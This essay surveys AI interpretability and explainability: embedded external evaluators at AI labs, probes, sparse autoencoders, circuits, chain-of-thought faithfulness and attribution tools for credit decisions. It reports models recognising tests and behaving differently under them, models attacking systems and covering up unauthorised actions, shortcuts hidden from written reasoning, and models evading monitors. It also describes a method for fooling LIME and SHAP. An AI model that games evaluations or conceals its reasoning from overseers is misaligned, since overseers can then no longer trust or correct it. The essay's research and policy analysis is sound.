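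Anthropic began hosting a team from METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

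The first results show how much difference redaction can make. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. It could also disagree with the company. After seeing private data, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

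OpenAI announced its own program with four organizations on November 16, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest training run of its kind, using intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. Goodfire will analyze model internals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behavior such as deception.

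Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth assessment, a voluntary pilot in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question bears directly on written reasoning, which no law in the table requires developers to preserve.

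In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this was much less than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

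Goodfire's role is the hardest of the four to count as outside scrutiny. Goodfire is the only one whose announced task centers on interpretability, but OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator couldn't treat it as an independent check.

Companies also choose these evaluators and agree on what they may examine. A regulator could use the evaluators' reports to decide where to look, but to verify METR's conclusions about Anthropic, it would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The European Commission could request that evidence under Article 91 of the AI Act if it needed it to assess compliance. California's rule that developers keep unredacted copies for five years would not apply, because it covers the documents that SB 53 requires them to publish, and METR's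 report isn't one of them.

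## The case that safety requires understanding a model's internals

Even a regulator with all of a developer's records would know mainly what the model has done so far. Many safety researchers think this isn't enough, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Its internal activity might reveal this even if its outputs don't.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would misbehave when nobody is watching. If a safe model would pass the evaluator's test 99% of the time and a dangerous one only half the time, a pass lowers that estimate to about 5%. But if a dangerous model detects the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.9%. More tests of the same kind hardly help, since the model will detect those too.

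Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behavior (conduct its developer did not intend) fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. But the model had also become much better at recognizing those tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity behind that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

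Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares judging a model's honesty from its behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be somewhat informative, but nobody would rely on them. Because training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive, Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably detect a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards.

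Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They argue that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developer's goals. But they are more cautious than Amodei, and think it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can catch the failures that behavioral methods miss.

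Part of Amodei's argument is now out of date. In 2025 Amodei saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use, and expected interpretability to be the most likely source of a "smoking gun". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) acknowledges that Claude and other models have since attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators can find traces of a break-in in computer logs without looking inside the model. The remaining case for looking inside is that it might catch such tendencies before the model acts on them, and might show afterwards what drove the action.

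### What a safety researcher needs that a refused borrower does not

Amodei also argues for interpretability on commercial and legal grounds. In mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations, he calls the opacity of AI models "literally a legal blocker" to using them. This overstates the US rules, since lenders can already use feature attribution to identify the reasons for a complex model's decisions. Amodei adds that Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations. The company therefore has a stake in equating the understanding needed for safety with the explanations those industries need, though the two overlap less than that suggests.

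| | Refused borrower | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that matter | The borrower's own application | All inputs, including rare ones and ones nobody has tried |
| Proof that something mattered | A different result when the input changes | Different behavior when the internal activity changes |
| Who might conceal the reason | The lender | The developer or the model itself |
| Effect of scrutiny | A fixed formula gives the same score whether or not anyone asks about it | The model may behave differently under test |

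A borrower does not need anything in the right-hand column. They can learn that two missed payments led to a refusal without a description of the network's internals, and a lender that sent such a description instead of its principal reasons would break the law.

The possibility that a model behaves differently under scrutiny also limits how developers can use what they find. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever a detector finds deceptive activity. Training can reduce the penalty equally well by making the model more honest or by shifting the deception into activity that the detector doesn't cover. Amodei therefore recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results, and should not consult them too often when deciding how to change the training, because each consultation lets the results influence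 training a little.

### Concepts as directions

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every word or word fragment. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of their techniques assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the point lies further in that direction the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues list this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, among the core hypotheses of the field.

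A lending network with only two neurons in its middle layer could still represent three things by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart: missed payments at (1, 0), a recent move at (−0.5, 0.87) and the special employer word at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so a researcher can learn little from its activity alone. If only the employer word is present, with a strength of 2, the activity of the two neurons is (−1, −1.73). To measure how far this activity extends in a given direction, the researcher multiplies it by that direction, number by number, and adds the results. The employer word's direction gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the other two each give −1, which counts as absent.

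The arrangement works less well when more features appear together. With missed payments and the employer word both at strength 2, each measures only 1. With all three features at strength 2, the activity is (0, 0), the same as for an application with none of them. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can tolerate this overlap if each feature is rarely active, because features are then rarely active together.

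One simple way to find a direction is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activity from the other. Once researchers know a direction, they can add to it or subtract from it while the model runs, which they call steering. When Anthropic amplified the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering shows whether a direction affects behavior, but it can't establish that the direction represents only what researchers think it does. The change they see may come from something else they disturbed.

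### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests whether a particular property, such as deception, can be read from the model's activity at a given moment. Researchers might record the activity during 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers and train a small classifier to separate them. A typical probe learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and converts the activity $h$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. This calculation takes so little computing that a developer can run it on every answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

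A probe may detect information that the model never uses, such as an applicant's initials in a lending network. What a probe detects also depends on its training examples. If all the deceptive examples contain an explicit plan to lie, the probe may miss a model that deceives without such a plan.

Someone has to think of a property before building a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without such a list. It converts the activity $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity as $\hat{h} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a direction it has learned. In a standard version, training minimizes

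$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The first term penalizes mistakes in rebuilding the activity, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A successful autoencoder would recover all three directions in the two-neuron network without being given them in advance. Researchers then check which texts activate each direction most strongly, and usually have another AI system label the direction.

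Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They included "genres of music that express discontent". But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

Autoencoders are most likely to miss rare concepts. An autoencoder that leaves out the employer word rebuilds the activity almost as well as one that includes it, so training does little to make it include the word. The technique also shows which concepts are active, but not what the model does with them.

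### Circuits

To find out how a model gets from one concept to the next, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on each other. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, and then the features for Texas and "capital" together activate the one for Austin. A researcher can test this account by replacing the activity for Texas with that for California. If the answer changes to Sacramento, the model used the state to find the capital.

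Interventions come closer to causal proof than any of the other techniques, but they can mislead when a network compensates for them. Suppose the part of a lending network that detects the employer word adds 200 points to the score. When a researcher suppresses it, another part that is normally inactive adds 150. The score drops by only 50, so the researcher concludes that the first part hardly matters. The DeepMind team calls this self-repair and cites it as one reason complete reverse-engineering still seems far off.

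Tracing circuits has also been slow. When Amodei wrote in 2025, Anthropic had found only a few, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Confirming a model's circuit for state capitals does not show how that model handles a request to delete its own logs.

### Turning activity into text

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns a piece of activity into text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original activity from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activity closely matches the original, because a text that makes this possible must carry much of the same information.

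The researchers score the match by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{E\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activity and $\bar{h}$ is the average. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. They first gave both copies practice with summaries of ordinary text, which typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

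In one test, the researchers used a poem to check whether the verbalizer's text describes something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to a mouse and its related words throughout the text, turned both versions back into activity, and steered the model along the difference between them. The steering succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

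The training goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and the verbalizer does invent details. For example, when a passage mentions a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims that recur across neighboring words are more likely to be true.

Anyone can catch a made-up king by reading the passage, but there is nothing to compare with a report that the model suspects a test. The researchers could only check that such reports were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given explanation, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. This is a good reason to treat the text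 as a lead and confirm it by other means, as the researchers did in their case studies. It is a weaker reason to discard the text, since investigators in other fields also follow leads that often turn out to be wrong. What the text leaves out is a bigger worry for anyone who wants assurance that a model is safe. Even at a score of 0.8, the text misses a fifth of the variance, which could include a concealed plan.

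### The argument that the search is misguided

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the search for mechanisms starts from a mistaken assumption. Large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by tracking molecules. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. Similarly, there may be no process behind a model's decision that is short enough for a person to grasp.

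They also argue that an advanced model is too large to explain fully in a paragraph. Its parameters fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so a full explanation would need to compress the model about a billion times. If that were possible, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation that fits in a paragraph will keep the general patterns and drop exceptions such as the hidden employer rule, and the risks are often in those exceptions.

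The field's track record also supports them. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model performed one task, but the explanation held up less well when the researchers slightly changed the questions' format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

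The argument from size works best against the goal of explaining everything about a model. Finding out whether a model currently treats its situation as a test doesn't require a summary of the whole model. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 got a useful answer from a very incomplete understanding. The essay came out before that work, and its phrase "roughly nonexistent" would be hard to defend now.

Their own proposal also involves examining a model's internals. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, studies patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, for instance to make a model more honest. They note that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components explain little. Steering and probes fit within this approach. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore mainly about whether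 to begin with the smallest parts, since both sides favor studying internals.

### Whether any method can be reliable enough

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) is an unusual critique because Nanda has spent years working on mechanistic interpretability. Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda expects that no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of AI far more capable than people.

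Nanda's reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no correct answers to check their results against, and that it is very hard to prove a model *isn't* deceptive. Researchers who find activity that drives a lie have evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may just have searched the wrong 3% of the model's concepts.

Behavioral tests have limits too. A sufficiently intelligent model might recognize them as tests, even when they are honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Nanda thinks people came to see interpretability as the only path to safety because they held behavioral methods to a stricter standard. Nanda would use both, since each can catch problems the other misses.

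How much an internal check adds to behavioral tests depends on whether the two miss the same models. Suppose the tests miss 20% of dangerous models and the internal check misses 30%. If the failures are unrelated, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. If the internal check also misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through. Training on interpretability results, which Amodei advises against, would teach models to pass both checks at once.

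Like Nanda, Amodei doesn't regard interpretability as the only defense. They differ mainly on how reliable it can become. Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems reliably by 2027. Nanda's view implies that a developer should never release a dangerous model just because interpretability tools found no problems in it.

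### Two leading teams change course

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that take many steps and write long chains of reasoning. Models had also begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they are being tested and gaming their tasks.

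For much of 2024, the team judged progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a given score meant for safety. The team learned more from testing practical predictions, several of which failed. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for.

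The team now ties its research to tasks with a checkable result, which it calls proxy tasks. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. The team also tries the simplest methods first. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method was a steering direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

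One reader objected that the approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers must always beat methods that need fewer resources on a task, the field will abandon methods that produce understanding in favor of those that perform best. Both objections would be stronger if there were plenty of time, but the DeepMind team thought artificial general intelligence might arrive within two to five years and preferred work that could be useful by then. The team still considered full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several.

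Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found a complete account hard to achieve, while turning the networks' activity into text was proving easier.

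Lindsey puts more weight on immediate need than the DeepMind team did. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers who monitor only outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, and explaining them often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A safety researcher investigating an incident asks much the same question as the refused borrower, why the system acted as it did in this case, but needs an answer that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

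Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are built on tools that turn the models' internal activity into text. As of late 2026, Anthropic does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

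## Do explanations tell the truth about the model?

EU law entitles people to learn what a company did with their data, US lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons, and Anthropic monitors its models partly through text that describes their internal activity. All of this assumes someone can explain a large model faithfully. The lender in the loan example could take its reasons directly from its own formula, but a lender with a complex model needs a tool that infers them. A safety researcher often starts from what the model writes about itself.

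### How a biased model gets innocent explanations

LIME is the best-known attribution tool besides SHAP. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results, making copies close to the original count more. The weights in the sum are the explanation. SHAP swaps some of the applicant's values for those of a reference group. Both explanations are therefore based mostly on applications that nobody sent, some of them unrealistic, such as one from a 22-year-old with thirty years at one address.

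Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies, and used it to switch between a discriminatory model $f$ and a harmless one $\psi$:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Real people get decisions from the discriminatory model, while the explanation tool mostly gets outputs from the harmless one. In the team's experiments, $f$ used only race or gender, and $\psi$ used one feature unrelated to either. The table shows how often each tool failed to rank race or gender first.

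| Records | What the hidden model used | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions that stayed the same in the version built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities, by crime rate | Racial makeup | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME decided every real case exactly as the discriminatory model would have. Fooling SHAP was harder because the detector misclassified some real people as altered copies, so the developer had to give up part of the discrimination.

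In a narrow sense neither tool malfunctioned, because the combined model does behave innocuously on altered applications. The mistake is assuming it treats real applicants the same way. Volkswagen's software worked on the same principle, and in both cases someone has to intend the deception. An examiner who read the code would find the detector. Researchers have also worked on defenses, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

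### Honest tools that disagree

Even an honest lender has to choose an explanation tool, and different tools can explain the same decision differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 had seen tools give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One remembered a loan denial with two explanations, one in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

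The team then measured the problem. Their simplest measure takes the top $k$ features from each of two explanations, $A_k$ and $B_k$, and calculates the overlap:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

Suppose one tool lists missed payments, income and address, in that order, and another lists income, missed payments and card debt. Their feature agreement is 2/3 because two of the three features appear in both lists. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, counts only features in the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

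Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. They agreed better on data about criminal defendants, which had seven features, than on data about German loan applicants, which had twenty. This is a concern for lenders, whose models can have hundreds of inputs.

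Some of the disagreement arises because the tools measure different things. Suppose a network adds points for income up to €80,000 and none beyond that. For an applicant who earns €90,000, a method that measures the effect of a small change will give income no importance, because another €1,000 makes no difference. A method that compares the applicant with the average will give it a lot. Both results are right, but someone who reads only that income is "important" or "unimportant" can't tell which effect the tool measured.

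When the team showed a group of practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite tool, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the tools agree more. That would make refusal letters more consistent, but two tools can agree and both miss the hidden employer rule.

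### When the explainer would rather not be challenged

This freedom of choice matters most when the two sides want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer debugging a model, who wants the most informative explanation available, with a bank that expects the applicant to contest its decision. The bank gains from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge. It can get one without a hidden detector by choosing the tool, its settings, the reference group, and even which of several equally accurate models to use.

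They show how much explanations can vary with these choices. With a common type of black box trained on the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for one trained on random labels. Even with the simple loan formula, a lender could keep missed payments out of the explanation by comparing the applicant with someone who has missed the same number.

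Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason. They also argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly, for instance by measuring whether it approves men and women at different rates.

That is good advice for examiners, but a refused applicant usually can't query anything. The hundred counterfactuals may also all be true. A bank that reports only one of them is being selective, but if the model stays the same, the applicant can still rely on being told that €15,000 more income would have been enough.

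*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post hoc explanations are inherently unstable, because a simple function can't match a complex one everywhere. This argument applies to LIME, which fits a simple function to the model, but not to a counterfactual, which describes how the model itself responds to one altered version of an application.

### A faithful explanation may not reveal a mistake

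Even a perfect explanation may not show an applicant whether a refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove this for several popular explanation methods in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

They judge a decision by the lender's own standard. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with features $x$ will repay, and let $\tau$ be the probability above which the lender is willing to lend. The correct decision is to lend if $p(x) > \tau$. The lender doesn't know $p(x)$, so it uses a model's estimate, $\hat{p}(x)$. The decision is wrong if the estimate and the true probability fall on different sides of $\tau$, or if the lender has wrong data about the applicant and the correct data would call for a different decision.

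Applicants don't know $p(x)$ either, but they have intuitions about it. One is that two nearly identical people should get the same decision. In the German loan data, the team found that a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not have helped, so the model appears to be wrong.

Their first theorem shows how little follows from this. It assumes that the intuition is correct for the two applications, so both deserve the same decision, and that the distance between them is less than some small number $\epsilon$. It concludes that the model makes a wrong decision *somewhere* within that distance, because the model treats the two differently and must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be in the application it approved, in which case the lender should have refused both.

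In a slightly adapted version of their counterexample, a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment. One applicant has a true chance of 20%, and the model estimates 40% and refuses. A very similar applicant has a true chance of 26%, and the model estimates 52% and accepts. The counterfactual is faithful and the intuition is correct, but the model's mistake was accepting the second applicant.

The theorem about LIME reaches a weaker conclusion. Suppose a higher income can only improve a person's chance of repaying, but LIME gives income a negative weight. The theorem assumes that LIME varies the features independently and only within the small neighborhood, and that its weighted sum fits the model with an average squared error smaller than the variance of the income term. Under these assumptions, the model's *estimate* is wrong somewhere nearby. A lender can misjudge someone's chances and still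 decide correctly, for example by estimating 80% for an applicant whose true chance is 60%.

A third theorem covers Anchors, a tool that looks for conditions that almost always produce the model's decision, such as a loan period over 31 months and a poor checking account. If these conditions conflict with a correct rule about who deserves a loan, and the two overlap enough, the model again makes a wrong decision in some nearby case.

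These results do not cover standard SHAP or mechanistic interpretability, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect that explanations alone would fall short there too. They also concern only decisions that are wrong by the lender's own standard. An explanation that reveals the use of race gives the applicant grounds for a complaint whether or not they would have repaid. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a lower standard, which is whether people get enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. By that standard, the 38-mark difference might be enough to start a dispute, though it is not enough to win one.

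Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can show a decision was wrong. The first two are incorrect data about the applicant and relevant facts that the model did not use. The third comes from training many models in the same way on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer its own model to the others, it had at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant. An attribution for the lender's model would not reveal that risk.

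### How the tools did on credit models

None of this matters to a borrower unless the tool identifies inputs that really affect the score. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, worked with Stanford researchers to test whether tools do this. Blattner and Spiess (2023) report the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

The team trained models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, ranging from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. For 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have refused, they used tools from five companies and four open-source tools to generate four reasons for each refusal.

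They then checked the reasons in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four inputs. If those inputs matter, the model should refuse most of these people too. Second, they improved the four inputs and compared the drop in predicted default risk with the drop from improving four random inputs or four closely related ones.

Some tools did well on both simple and complex models, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. The best tools all used SHAP and chose the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their direction, worked for simple models but performed poorly on complex ones. Ignoring direction is an elementary mistake because it can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal.

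The good tools also largely agreed, especially once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. This makes Krishna and colleagues' results less alarming for credit decisions, since a refusal letter would normally describe all three as late mortgage payments.

Blattner and Spiess are careful not to claim that any tool found the most important inputs. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so they could show only that one tool beat another, or beat chance. The credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test how inputs are turned into the wording of a letter. Their models were also less refined than those lenders use.

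In *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting Policy Findings* (2023), FinRegLab expresses "cautious optimism" and suggests that regulators could give guidance on what lenders should look for in a tool. The results support a stricter requirement, because some tools on the market did no better than chance. A lender should have to show that the tool it uses works on its own model. The CFPB asked for something like this in a 2022 circular, which it withdrew in 2025.

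### What models write about themselves

Language models can explain themselves in words, which makes their explanations easier to read than a list of weights but not necessarily more faithful. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was about 92. Another worked out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

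The model learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the calculation, so the mismatch is not necessarily deception. It is harmless for this sum, because the school method also gives 95. But a language model that rejects a job application may give the reasons a recruiter would give, regardless of what produced the rejection.

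There is more reason to expect written reasoning to be faithful, because a model produces it before the answer and may need it to get there. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results have to appear in the text in some form. But the text may still leave out something that influenced the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues say the relationship between the reasoning a model shows and its output is unclear.

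Researchers can measure how often a model's explanation omits an influence on its answer by planting that influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the team checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

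These models are now old, and omitting an influence is not the same as making a false statement about it. The importance of these rates also depends on how many explanations a reader sees. If a model mentions an improper influence a quarter of the time, and each case is independent, a developer who reads 20 cases has a 99.7% chance of seeing it mentioned at least once, while a job applicant who gets one explanation has only a 25% chance.

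Developers can make the omissions worse by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task). By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

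Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Across the Model Lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how easily people can monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. If this continues, better models will need their written reasoning less, even if nobody penalizes it.

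The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did when the monitor saw only their actions. Even so, the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

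Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A developer has good reason to investigate if a model writes about a plan to cheat, but the model may also have such a plan and not write about it. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text, can also leave things out, so their output calls for the same caution.

### Tests with a known answer

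Most of these disputes last because nobody knows what the right explanation would have been. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose mechanism they already know and checking whether an explanation method finds it. Slack and colleagues built their models to use only race or gender, so they could tell that LIME was wrong about them. Blattner and Spiess trained their models on real data and didn't know exactly what the models had learned, so they could not check any tool this way.

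A regulator could commission a test of this kind for credit. Researchers might train 100 realistic models, plant a hidden rule like the employer bonus in half of them, and give all 100 to the companies that sell explanation tools without revealing which ones have the rule. The researchers would then count how often each tool identified the input that cost an applicant the most points, how often it found the hidden rule, and how often it reported a rule that wasn't there. The last count matters because a tool could flag all 50 models that have a hidden rule just by flagging every model.

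Researchers have already built similar tests for language models. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) converts a human-readable program into the parameters of a small network, so researchers can compare their findings about the network with the program. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of models' accounts of themselves. The team trained models to choose between options such as loans or apartments according to randomly chosen weights. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, and they improved with practice. So a model's account of itself isn't always just a plausible story, though the addition example shows that it can be.

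Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those a model learns by itself. A program compiled into a small network is much tidier than anything in a commercial model, so a method could pass every test of this kind and still fail on a commercial model. Tests with a known answer are therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for showing that a method works. They would be more convincing if they included models that had learned a rule from ordinary data, as the pneumonia network probably did with asthma, and if other teams could repeat them. Barez and colleagues note a growing demand in interpretability research for claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong.

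Some disagreements between explanations would remain even if we knew every mechanism in the model. A test can show that a tool has attributed a result to the wrong input. But if, for example, missed payments and a recent move jointly cause a loss, a test can't determine how much of it to attribute to each, because that depends on what the applicant wants to know.

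## Can people act on the explanations they get?

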